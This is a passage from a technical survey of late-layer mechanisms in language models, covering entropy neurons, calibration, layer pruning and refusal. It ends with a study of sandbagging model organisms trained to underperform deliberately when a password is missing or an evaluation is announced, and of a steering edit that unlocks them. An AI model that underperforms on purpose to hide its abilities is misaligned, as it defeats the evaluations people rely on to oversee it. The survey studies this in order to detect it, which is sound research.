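In all three early models, one head was enough to reverse the average preference. In the fully trained 1B model, removing it reduced the logit gap by 1.59 but almost never changed which name scored higher, because other components also favoured the correct name. The same head can therefore determine the choice in one model and only its margin in another. The early result is limited because, at step 2,000, the two names ranked about 15th and 29th on average in Pythia-160M's whole vocabulary, so their order often did not determine the next word. The head in Pythia-410M is also only just past the middle of the stack.

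### Neurons that rescale every logit

Another group of neurons in the last MLP seems, at first, to do nothing. Their output vectors are unusually long, which is odd because training penalizes large weights, so a model should keep long vectors only if they are useful. Yet they barely favour any token over another. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, measured this as

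$$\text{LogitVar}(w) = \text{Var}_v\left(\frac{w_v \cdot w}{\lVert w_v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

where $w$ is the neuron's output vector and $w_v$ is the unembedding row of token $v$. If the variance is close to zero, the neuron moves all logits by about the same amount, and the softmax ignores a change that is the same for every token. Researchers call these entropy neurons because they mainly affect the entropy of the output, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens.

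Entropy neurons work by writing almost entirely into a near-null space of the unembedding matrix, a set of directions in the residual stream that the matrix turns into almost no change in any logit. Stolfo and colleagues ranked directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream by how strongly the matrix amplifies them (its singular values). The values drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th, so the last dozen or so directions form the near-null space.

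The added vector does make the stream longer, and the final normalization divides by the stream's size. Let $u$ be a vector in the near-null space, at right angles to the stream $h$. Leaving aside the learned constants in the normalization, the new logits are

$$z' \approx z \cdot \frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2 + \lVert u\rVert^2}}$$

Every logit shrinks by the same factor. To halve them, as in the example with A, B and C, $u$ would have to be $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.7) times as long as $h$.

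To test this explanation, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation $n_i$ with its average $\bar n_i$, which changes the final vector to $h^{-i} = h_L + (\bar n_i - n_i)\,w_i$. They measured the effect on the loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the model's error on the actual next token) in two ways:

$$\text{TE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\left|\mathcal{L}\big(W_U N(h_L)\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(W_U N(h^{-i})\big)\right|$$

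$$\text{DE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\left|\mathcal{L}\big(W_U N(h_L)\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(W_U N_{\text{fixed}}(h^{-i})\big)\right|$$

The total effect, TE, is measured with the normalization free to respond to the change. The direct effect, DE, is measured with the divisor held at its value from the original run. The share of the effect that passes through the divisor is $1 - \text{DE}/\text{TE}$. On 25,600 tokens of web text, the two effects hardly differed for 100 random neurons but differed substantially for the six entropy neurons. For some of those six, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Llama-2-7B also has a distinct group of entropy neurons. Replacing their activations with averages changed the entropy of the model's output but rarely its top token.

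These neurons seem to protect the model against confident mistakes. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. The model became very confident during the copy, and one entropy neuron became more active and reduced that confidence. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first passage, the output's entropy fell by up to 70%. The neuron's activity depended on attention heads in layers 6 and 7 of 12 (50% and 58%) that detect repetition, so this adjustment in the last layer responds to a signal from the middle of the stack.

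Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the role of the normalization by replacing its variable divisor with a constant in every layer of GPT-2 models, fine-tuning as they went. Ablating the three strongest entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect once the divisor was constant. The altered model was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original. However, fine-tuning with the normalization left in place also weakened these neurons, and Baroni and colleagues suspect that other changes contributed to the overconfidence.

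### Entropy neurons in newer models

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found that entropy neurons sometimes change a Llama model's greedy answer, which they could not do if they only rescaled the logits. The researchers gave models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and recorded whether the greedy answer came from the prompt, from the model's own knowledge or from neither. They then replaced the activations of the last layer's entropy neurons with averages.

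In Phi-1.5, where they selected 12 neurons, this switched 2.5% of the answers that had come from neither source to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. In Llama-3-8B, it switched 6.2%. Answers from the model's own knowledge were much more stable. In Phi-1.5, 0.4% of them switched to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.2% for random sets. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, the overall effect was larger than that of about 91% and 92% of random sets, so it could be chance.

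Llama's final normalization multiplies and divides but adds nothing, so rescaling cannot reorder its tokens. The neurons must therefore also move some logits relative to others, enough to change the chosen token in a few close cases. They also may not be quite the same kind of neuron. In Llama-3-8B, the neurons that write most into the near-null space have shorter output vectors than other neurons, so Tighidet and colleagues dropped length as a criterion. The argument that the model must need these neurons because it keeps them large despite a training penalty on large weights therefore doesn't apply to Llama-3-8B.

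### Neurons that follow word frequency

When a model has little to go on, a reasonable fallback is to predict tokens in proportion to how often they occur in text. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that move the output towards or away from this fallback, and called them token frequency neurons. They defined a direction across the vocabulary,

$$v_{\text{freq}} = \log p_{\text{freq}} - \text{mean}(\log p_{\text{freq}})$$

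where $p_{\text{freq}}$ holds each token's frequency in the training data. To measure how much of a neuron's effect follows this direction, they ablated the neuron and then put the logits' component along it back to its original value:

$$\tilde z^{-i} = z^{-i} + \frac{(z - z^{-i})\cdot v_{\text{freq}}}{\lVert v_{\text{freq}}\rVert^2}\, v_{\text{freq}}$$

The change in loss that remains after the correction is the direct effect, and the change without the correction is the total effect. For five selected neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the direct effect was clearly smaller than the total effect, which means that much of what they do follows word frequency. The researchers also found such neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B.

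Unlike pure rescaling, adding a multiple of $v_{\text{freq}}$ to the logits can change the top token. Suppose a rare token has a logit of 2.0 and a common one has 1.5, and their entries in $v_{\text{freq}}$ are −1 and 3. Adding 0.2 times $v_{\text{freq}}$ gives 1.8 and 2.1, so the common token now ranks higher. One of the neurons in Pythia-410M instead suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, which lowers the model's confidence, apparently because the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than they occur. Stolfo and colleagues measured how these neurons affected the loss and the shape of the output distribution, so how often they change the top token remains unclear.

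### Two errors in direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution would miss most of what an entropy neuron does, because the method holds the divisor in the final normalization fixed and an entropy neuron acts mainly by changing that divisor. The method also misestimates the effects of attention heads. Baroni and colleagues compared its estimate for every head in GPT-2 Small with the effect of subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream. The average error was 49% of the average effect. In the version of the model with a constant divisor, the error was zero.

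This matters more for confidence than for choice. If an analyst subtracts a component's contribution from the logits of A and B but keeps the old divisor, both results are wrong by the same positive factor, so the method still shows correctly which of the two would lead. (GPT-2's normalization also adds a constant, which can upset this in close cases. Llama's does not.)

The method can also credit a component with output that never reaches the end of the stack. Elhage and colleagues suggested that models reuse the limited space in the residual stream, with some components clearing what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found an example in a four-layer model. They tracked how much of one head's output, $b$, was present in the stream, $a$, at each stage:

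$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

The head is in layer 1 of 4 (25%). The ratio rose to about 1 after the head ran and stayed there until layer 3 (75%), where it fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in layer 3 were writing the opposite of the layer 1 head's output. When the researchers kept that output out of the vectors those heads copy, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the layer 3 heads were removing the output in response to their input.

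Direct logit attribution treats the writing and the erasing as separate contributions. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and by this method the layer-1 head appears to favour "bottom" over "top". Janiak and colleagues then fed that head unrelated text 300 times. Its apparent contribution hardly changed, so it could not have been responding to the prompt. They chose this prompt and three others to expose the problem, but on random text the erasing heads still cancelled about 61% of the layer-1 head's apparent contribution on average.

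The same error could make an override appear where there is none. Viewed in isolation, a late head that subtracts from the correct answer's logit seems to work against that answer, but it may only be erasing an earlier component's output that happened to point in the same direction. Patching the earlier component can distinguish the two, because a head that is only erasing should stop subtracting once that output is gone. Janiak and colleagues also recommend checking prompts with different correct answers, since spurious contributions tend to cancel out over many prompts. Their evidence comes from a single head in a very small model, and erasure may be more or less common in larger ones.

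### Confidence from layer to layer

A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into groups $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, used the logit lens to measure accuracy and calibration error at every layer of the 32-layer model Phi-2 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Accuracy began to rise at layer 22 (72% of depth, counting from 0) and levelled off at about layer 26 (84%). Calibration error kept growing until about layer 28 (91%), then fell until the output. So the model reached its final accuracy before its overconfidence began to fall. That fall began at about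 the depth where the Jacobian lens places the start of the output band in Claude. Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B showed similar trends, but on reasoning tasks accuracy kept rising gradually, and the researchers could not separate the two phases.

This is some of the best evidence that the last layers adjust confidence after the choice, but a flat accuracy curve does not prove that the answers stopped changing, because as many may have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right. An accuracy curve would show the last MLP's 7,674 gains and 3,530 losses in GPT-2 Small only as a modest rise.

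Entropy neurons explain little of the correction in Phi-2. Joshi and colleagues rebuilt the unembedding without its weakest 5% to 15% of directions, and the calibration error changed only slightly. They also averaged the directions in which the last three layers moved the residual stream. Adding a little of this average improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on questions from other datasets. The averaged direction was not confined to the near-null space. Adding it may slightly strengthen what those layers already do, since it comes from their own updates. The direction found in Phi-2 did not work in Mistral or Llama-2.

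The overconfidence before the correction may partly come from the lens. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) examined recursive language models, which reuse the same layers, by stopping them early and finding the temperature that best corrected their confidence. (Temperature divides every logit, so a temperature of 2 halves them.) The best temperature was between 1.38 and 1.63 at every shortened depth and dropped to about 1 only at full depth. In models trained at varying depths, it was close to 1 throughout. An unembedding trained only on final-layer vectors may be overconfident on any others. That could explain why Phi-2 looks overconfident at layer 28, but not why its error then declines over several layers.

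In languages other than English, the last layers can make calibration worse. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight families of models on translated multiple-choice questions in *Beyond the Final Layer*. LLaMA3's calibration error was 4.6% in English but averaged 23.1% over 14 other languages. The researchers recorded the probability of the model's final answer at each layer, so the choice stayed the same and only the confidence varied. In English, calibration improved all the way to the last layer. In many of the other languages, it was best from layer 24 of 32 (75%) in LLaMA3 and from layer 26 of 32 (81%) in Aya, a multilingual model, and then got worse. LLaMA-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training mainly on English has fitted the last layers to English text.

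Part of this pattern could arise without any special calibration in those layers. Aya ends up overconfident, so if its confidence in the final answer starts near zero, that confidence must pass through the right level on the way up, and the calibration error will tend to dip there. This explanation fits LLaMA3 less well, because LLaMA3 ends up underconfident in the other languages.

Probe results also point to the middle layers, but these probes measure whether the model's internal state indicates that its answer is right. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found the best-calibrated estimates between layers 16 and 24 in most models, with calibration often worsening towards the output. In an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model examined in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), probes best distinguished right forecasts from wrong ones at layers 19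 to 24 of 36 (53% to 67% of the model's depth). Two types of probe did this equally well, but only one was persistently overconfident, so a probe's calibration depends on its design as well as on the layer it reads. Uncertainty may also have little effect on how a prediction develops across layers. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* applied the tuned lens to five models and 12 datasets and found that the final token's probability followed much the same path whether the model was certain or not.

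The training that turns a base model into an assistant often makes it overconfident, but entropy neurons do not seem to be the cause. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found nearly the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, before and after this training. However, the study compared the neurons' weights but not their activity, and considered only neurons with long output vectors, which may have excluded the relevant ones in Llama models. *DiCal* (2026) traces the overconfidence both to a shift in the final output and to a divergence from the base model that begins at an earlier layer. To correct this, it applies a single temperature to all logits, which changes how often the model gives its less likely answers but not which answer is most likely.

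## Whether behaviour survives the removal of late layers

Running the model without its late layers is a more direct way to find out what they contribute. Early exit stops the model partway through. Layer removal, or pruning, instead cuts out a block of layers and passes the residual stream from just before the block to the layer just after it. If layers 22 to 30 of 32 are removed, layer 31 receives the output of layer 21, and the end of the stack still runs.

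When the output changes a lot, either something depended on the missing block or layer 31 could not handle the unfamiliar input. A small change is harder to interpret. The block may do very little, or other layers may compensate for its absence. The test may also be too easy. To get a multiple-choice question right, for example, a damaged model only has to score the correct letter above three others.

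### Cutting out the deeper layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, used pruning to ask where models store knowledge. They looked for the block of $n$ layers that changed the direction of the stream least. For a block starting at layer $\ell$, they compared the vector entering the block with the vector leaving it, at the last token:

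$$d(\ell, n) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_{\ell-1}\cdot h_{\ell+n-1}}{\lVert h_{\ell-1}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell+n-1}\rVert}\right)$$

This angular distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 0.1 if they are 18 degrees apart and 1 if they point in opposite directions. The researchers averaged it over 10,000 samples of web text, removed the block with the smallest average and connected the layers on either side. They then "healed" most of the pruned models with a small amount of fine-tuning on more web text, so that the remaining layers could adjust to each other.

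Llama-2-70B has 80 layers, and its accuracy on MMLU hardly changed until 40% to 50% of them (32 to 40 layers) were removed. It then dropped abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy collapsed sooner in other models, after the removal of 20% of the layers in the first Qwen models, 25% in Phi-2 and about 35% in Mistral-7B. The blocks with the smallest distances were mostly deep in the stack, which is why the paper's title calls the deeper layers ineffective.

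The last layer was an exception. Blocks that included it had the largest or nearly the largest distances, and Gromov and colleagues conclude that one should never remove it. Their results therefore do not show whether a behaviour could depend on that layer.

The layers just before the last one also contributed to accuracy. The researchers tried a simpler method that always removed the deepest layers except the last. Without healing, Llama-2-70B's accuracy fell quickly towards chance as they removed more layers. After healing, it did about as well as when they had chosen the block by angular distance. They take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the join and doesn't teach the model anything new, which is plausible because the fine-tuning used at most 328 million tokens of general text. But the model answered well without those layers only after training had changed the others. The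 original model may still have used its late layers, even though the healed model can do the task without them.

MMLU scores also did not reflect all of the damage. On ordinary text, the healed models' next-token loss rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, with no sudden jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed. To see which abilities declined, Gromov and colleagues tested Llama-2-70B on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how an everyday scene continues. Both scores fell as soon as they removed any layers. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, its accuracy stayed flat for a while, as it had without reasoning. The researchers concluded that the deeper layers help with reasoning more than with producing long answers. This comparison is weak because the intact model scored only about 43% on MMLU in this format, compared with 69% when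 it answered directly.

### One layer at a time

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) removed single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models without any fine-tuning, or swapped two neighbouring layers. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions on a broad sample of text. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so the exact order of these layers seems to matter less than having them all.

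The models were much more sensitive to changes at the ends of the stack. Deleting or moving the first layer made every model spread its predictions over a great many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

From these results and from measurements of attention, probes and neurons, Lad and colleagues propose that models work in four stages:

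| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization (first layers) | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering (up to about 50% of depth) | Works out features such as a word's meaning in context | Probes for word meaning do best near the middle, while the logit lens is still very uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling (from about 50%) | Turns features into candidates for the next token | Prediction neurons appear and are most common at about 85% of depth |
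| Residual sharpening (roughly the last 10%) | Clears leftover features and unlikely candidates | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, and MLP outputs grow |

To test the last stage, the researchers ran some blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks in the second half of the stack made the final prediction more certain, as one would expect if those layers sharpen it. The experiment doesn't establish that the choice is already made by then, although the name "sharpening" suggests it is, since suppression can also make a correct answer less likely.

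Lad and colleagues note that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer can belong to several stages and that individual tokens may follow different paths. Their robustness figures are also averages over ordinary text. Even when a model kept 95% of its top predictions, a behaviour that appears only on rare prompts could fall entirely within the 5% that changed.

### Tests that need more than a letter

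How much the deeper layers seem to matter depends on how researchers score the answers. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU in several ways. When they compared the probabilities of the given options, only the first few layers mattered. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle and deeper layers also caused large losses. The models and the benchmark were the same, so the deeper layers had seemed unimportant because the first test was too easy.

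Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell sharply when Song and colleagues removed layer 6, 23 or 35 (19%, 67% and 100% of the way through its 36 layers, counting from 0), with the largest losses over 50 percentage points. Removing a single attention head from layer 35, the last layer, could lower accuracy by about 60 points. The researchers call such heads "reasoning heads". That name is doubtful, because a head in the last layer can change which token the model writes but cannot pass an intermediate result to another layer at the same token. Without the head, the model may be unable to write down a step that earlier layers had worked out, and each wrong token then becomes part of the input for the next one.

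The important layers also differed between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing early and middle layers hurt GSM8K performance the most, and the deeper layers mattered less.

Fine-tuning a pruned model restores some abilities better than others. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed 25% of the layers from several models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on responses that the intact models had written. Llama-3.1-8B recovered to about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests, but to only 63.4% on tasks that required writing, such as a maths solution or a program.

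The researchers then retrained all the weights on GSM8K's own training problems to make recovery as easy as they could. Llama's accuracy, which had fallen from 79.3% to 0.9% after pruning, recovered to 51.5%. Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 89.4% to 2.1%, then recovered to 65.2%. Mistral-7B's reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% before pruning.

Part of the loss was in simple arithmetic. One pruned model set up a problem correctly, then multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364. To separate arithmetic from the difficulty of writing a long answer, Shrestha and colleagues gave the models questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. Average accuracy over three model families fell from 72.5% to 29% after pruning and recovered to 51.1% with fine-tuning. Even a single-token test can therefore expose the damage if the model has to compute that token.

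Even much longer retraining may not restore the lost performance. The researchers also examined a public model that has half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and had been trained on about 94 billion more tokens. After additional fine-tuning, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original model's score. They treat this result as suggestive only, because the model's makers had chosen the layers and the training data differently.

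### Choosing which layers to remove

Some of this damage may come from removing the wrong layers. Gromov and colleagues chose layers mainly by similarity, removing those that barely changed the direction of the stream, and Shrestha and colleagues used a similar rule in many of their experiments. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* that similarity is a poor guide to a layer's importance. In the 32-layer model OLMo, layer 16 hardly changes the stream's direction, yet removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. Across layers and tasks, the similarity score correlated moderately with the effect of removal in Pythia (−0.46) and very weakly in OLMo (−0.15).

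The likely reason is that later layers can amplify a small change. The researchers prove an extreme case of this. For any set of distinct labelled inputs, they can construct a transformer that labels every input correctly but mislabels all of them once the layer with the lowest similarity score is removed. That score can be arbitrarily close to zero. The proof shows that such a model is possible, but not that trained models often work this way.

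Their alternative is to measure the loss of accuracy directly:

$$\text{relevance}(\ell) = 1 - \frac{\max(\text{acc}_{-\ell} - r,\; 0)}{\max(\text{acc} - r,\; 0)}$$

Here $\text{acc}$ is the full model's accuracy, $\text{acc}_{-\ell}$ is its accuracy without layer $\ell$, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. If removing a layer lowers accuracy from 80% to 58% on four-option questions, the model keeps 33 of its 55 points above chance, so the layer's relevance is 0.4. A negative score means the model does better without the layer.

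Hinostroza and colleagues used this score to repeat the earlier comparison on Llama-3-8B. They repeatedly removed the least relevant layer and rescored the rest. HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% with 22% of the layers gone, and GSM8K accuracy hardly fell after the first two removals. So the choice of layers caused at least some of the immediate damage to reasoning that Gromov and colleagues observed.

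The size of the correction is uncertain because the two methods differed in more than the ranking. One removed a continuous block, while the other removed layers one by one. When Hinostroza and colleagues used the same step-by-step procedure with both rankings and removed 25% of the model, HellaSwag accuracy was 71.5% with their score and 69.5% with similarity, compared with 78.9% for the intact model. The ranking made a much larger difference on MMLU, where accuracy was 63.0% with their score and 44.1% with similarity, compared with 65.1% for the intact model. All eight benchmarks in that comparison were multiple-choice, so the results don't conflict with those of Shrestha and colleagues, who removed as much of their models and found the worst losses on tasks that required written solutions.

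The same experiments make it hard to say where an ability is located. Removing layer 23 of Mistral-7B raised accuracy by about 25% on a maths dataset and lowered it by about 6% on a programming dataset. Removing one layer could also raise or lower another's relevance. After the researchers fine-tuned the pruned models, removing a random 25% of the layers worked about as well as choosing them by either ranking. Fine-tuning therefore removes much of the evidence about which layers the original model relied on.

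Other ablations place reasoning in the middle of the stack. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, skipped one layer $s$ at a time in Qwen3-8B-Base and measured how much this changed what each later layer $\ell$ added to the stream:

$$D(s, \ell) = \frac{\lVert \Delta_\ell - \bar\Delta_\ell \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_\ell \rVert}$$

where $\Delta_\ell$ is the layer's contribution in a normal run and $\bar\Delta_\ell$ is its contribution when layer $s$ is missing. Skipping middle layers tended to cause the largest changes. But this measure cannot detect the importance of the last layer, because no later layer exists for it to disturb.

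A second experiment measured how removing attention heads affected accuracy. Zhang and colleagues scored each head by whether its activity suggested that it combined information or merely preserved it. The combining heads were mostly in the middle layers. In Gemma3-12B, accuracy fell most when the combining heads were removed first, less when heads were removed at random, and least when the preserving heads were removed first. The scores came from only ten GSM8K questions, though the same pattern appeared in five models. This pattern fits the losses that Song and colleagues measured in Llama. It doesn't explain the loss from removing Qwen3-8B's last layer, unless that layer was needed to write the solution rather than to find it.

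### How other layers hide a removal

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses a small model to explain how a backup can hide the loss of an important layer. One component writes $x$, which normally equals the correct value $u$. A backup component reads $x$ and adds $b$, giving $y = x + b$. The value of $b$ is zero when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise.

In a normal run, $y = u$ and the first component supplies all of it. If a researcher sets that component's output $x$ to zero, the backup supplies $u$ instead and $y$ stays the same. The ablation therefore shows no effect, even though the first component supplied all of $y$ in the normal run.

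The researchers found an imperfect version of this in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, which has 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For each layer, they compared the direct effect on the top token's logit (what the layer sends straight to the unembedding) with the total effect of the replacement, which includes the responses of later layers. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though it should have been at least as large if nothing compensated.

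In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 (56%) made attention layer 20 (63%) contribute more to the correct answer. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLPs normally lower the top token's logit, much as suppression neurons do, and they lowered it less when the attention layer was no longer promoting that token.

These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 logits to an answer that leads by 1.5. Removing the layer without compensation would put the answer 0.5 behind. With 70% compensation, the answer loses only 0.6 and still leads by 0.9, so a test that checks only the top token would find no effect.

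A model can compensate for a removed layer only if later layers can respond. At layer 23 (72% of depth), the later layers' response accounted for 92% of the variation in how the rest of the model changed, and almost all of that response came from MLPs. Very late layers had little effect beyond their direct effect on the output. If removing one of the final layers changes nothing, later layers probably didn't repair the damage, though earlier layers may already have put the answer well ahead of the alternatives. A null result is much harder to interpret for a layer at 70% of depth.

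Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models also compensate for the loss of single attention heads, on both ordinary text and factual prompts. The amount varied between heads and was noisy. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that they traced part of the repair to the normalization, which scales up the rest of the stream if removing a head makes it shorter. It also cautions that setting a component to zero can push it outside its normal range of values, so apparent repair may partly be a response to an input that never occurs in normal use.

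### Losing a behaviour and keeping the ability

Removing late layers shows that a behaviour is located in them only if the behaviour disappears while the ability behind it remains. If both disappear, the removal may have broken the model. A convincing experiment would also remove the same number of layers elsewhere, to check that the behaviour isn't just fragile. It would avoid fine-tuning afterwards, because fine-tuning could bring the behaviour back or remove what was left of it.

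Shrestha and colleagues found a small example of a layer's removal changing a model's behaviour without lowering its task scores. When they removed layer 24 of Mistral-7B (counting from 0, about 78% of the way through its 32 layers), the model still gave valid answers but then kept rambling. They noticed this by reading the outputs and did not investigate whether that layer normally controls when the model stops.

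Several studies have tested how the refusal of harmful requests depends on depth. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that pruning small models lowered their refusal rates on unsafe prompts in every family tested, from 66–97% to 29–51%. Pruning also damaged other capabilities, so this drop alone doesn't show that the removed layers were specifically responsible for refusal.

The fine-tuning data strongly affected how often the pruned model refused prompts. The intact Qwen model in that study refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Fine-tuning the pruned model with some safety examples restored this pattern, including the excessive refusal of harmless prompts. A version fine-tuned without safety examples refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. A researcher who looked only at fine-tuned models could conclude that refusal had survived the pruning or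 that it had not, depending on the data.

*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the required result, but in an unusual kind of model. A recurrent-depth model runs the same block of layers several times, and whoever deploys it can choose fewer loops to save money. The researchers measured the "refusal gap", the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing therefore scores zero.

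With two of its usual four loops, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 89% of its accuracy on GSM8K and 78% of its refusal gap. With one loop, those figures fell to 40% and 16%. Yet a probe could distinguish harmful from harmless requests almost as well after one loop as after four, so the later loops apparently turned that distinction into a refusal.

The evidence that models lose refusal before ability is weaker than the title suggests. At one loop, the difference between the loss of refusal and the loss of ability was statistically clear in only one of the three models compared. Many one-loop answers were also too garbled to score, so only 98 of the 260 harmful prompts could be scored for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. The gap between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it was large in all three models.

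In ordinary transformers, by contrast, removing layers reduced maths accuracy more than refusal. When Azizi and colleagues removed two of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, it kept 62.5% of its maths accuracy and 89.4% of its refusal gap. Qwen2.5-1.5B showed a similar difference after losing one layer. Heavier pruning left Qwen3-1.7B unable to answer at all, which would look safe if only harmful replies were counted. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) also places refusal before the end of the stack. It transplants weights between base models and their safety-trained versions, and identifies MLP layers and blocks in the middle of the network as encoding refusal.

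None of these studies found late layers in an ordinary transformer whose removal took away refusal but left other abilities intact. But whether a model's refusal depends on late computation may be a result of how it was trained. Azizi and colleagues tested this in their recurrent models. After standard safety training, which corrects only the output of the last loop, a model separated harmful from harmless requests well at full depth but poorly after one loop. When they applied the same training at randomly chosen depths, the model separated them much better after one loop, and its maths accuracy at full depth matched that of the original model. At least in these models, training helped determine how late the behaviour appeared, so a behaviour deliberately trained into a model need not appear at the same depth as ordinary refusal.

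## Where models trained to withhold answers make the switch

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test while keeping the ability it measures. To study it, researchers build model organisms, which are models given an unwanted behaviour on purpose. Researchers know what triggers the behaviour, so they can run the same question with and without the trigger and look for the layer where the two runs diverge. These models are the closest available test of whether deliberate concealment could happen in the late layers.

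Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, built 48 organisms from Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers), Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B (32 layers each). Three simply had an instruction to answer badly. The other 45 had extra training, in three groups of 15:

- Models with a password lock answered correctly only if a password appeared in the prompt.
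- Models trained by reinforcement learning answered wrongly if the prompt announced an evaluation.
- "Circuit-broken" models had a password lock and further training that changed their internal states throughout a band of layers whenever the password was missing.

All of them answered four-option school science questions in an "honest" condition and a "locked" one, in which they withheld the answer.

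The models with an ordinary password lock must have worked out the right answers even when locked, because they scored between 0% and 4%, while guessing would have scored about 25%. In 10 of the 15 reinforcement-learning runs, the locked model instead gave the same letter for every question, which requires no knowledge of the answer.

### Editing one direction at one layer

At each layer, Tan and colleagues averaged the residual stream at the last token over 40 questions, once for each condition. They called the direction from the locked average to the honest one the sandbagging axis:

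$$v_\ell = \frac{\bar h_\ell^{\text{honest}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{locked}}}{\lVert \bar h_\ell^{\text{honest}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{locked}} \rVert}$$

The product $h_\ell \cdot v_\ell$ is a single number, the stream's coordinate along this axis. During a locked run, the researchers replaced it with its honest average at one layer and left the rest of the vector unchanged:

$$h_\ell \;\rightarrow\; h_\ell + (t_\ell - h_\ell \cdot v_\ell)\,v_\ell, \qquad t_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\text{honest}} \cdot v_\ell$$

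They made this edit at every token position. The edit sets the same value for every question, so it cannot supply the answer. If accuracy returns, the model must already have the answer or compute it in the remaining layers.

Recovery, $R$, is the share of lost accuracy that an edit restores. It is calculated as for activation patching, but with accuracy in place of logits. One Llama model scored 89% when honest and 2% when locked. An edit at layer 15 of 32 (47% depth) raised the locked score to 90%, a gain of 88 points after a loss of 87, so $R$ was 1.01.

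The axis captures any consistent difference between the two conditions, so the method can't establish Tan and colleagues' claim that the axis carries the model's "sandbagging intent". For a password lock, one such difference is whether the prompt contains the password, so the edit may work by making the model respond as if the password were there.

### When one edit should be enough

The researchers' causal model divides the stream into the coordinate on the axis and everything else. Early layers detect the trigger and write a withholding signal onto the axis. A later layer reads that signal along with the rest of the stream and settles on a letter, a step called the answer commit. From then on, the letter is in the rest of the stream, and changing the coordinate no longer affects it. A single edit should therefore work only at layers where

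$$\ell_{\text{last write}} \;\le\; \ell \;\le\; \ell_{\text{first commit}}$$

A later layer can write the signal again if the edit comes too early, and by the time of a late edit the model has already selected the wrong letter. If layers keep writing the signal after the model first commits to a letter, no single layer avoids both problems, and full recovery may require edits at several layers.

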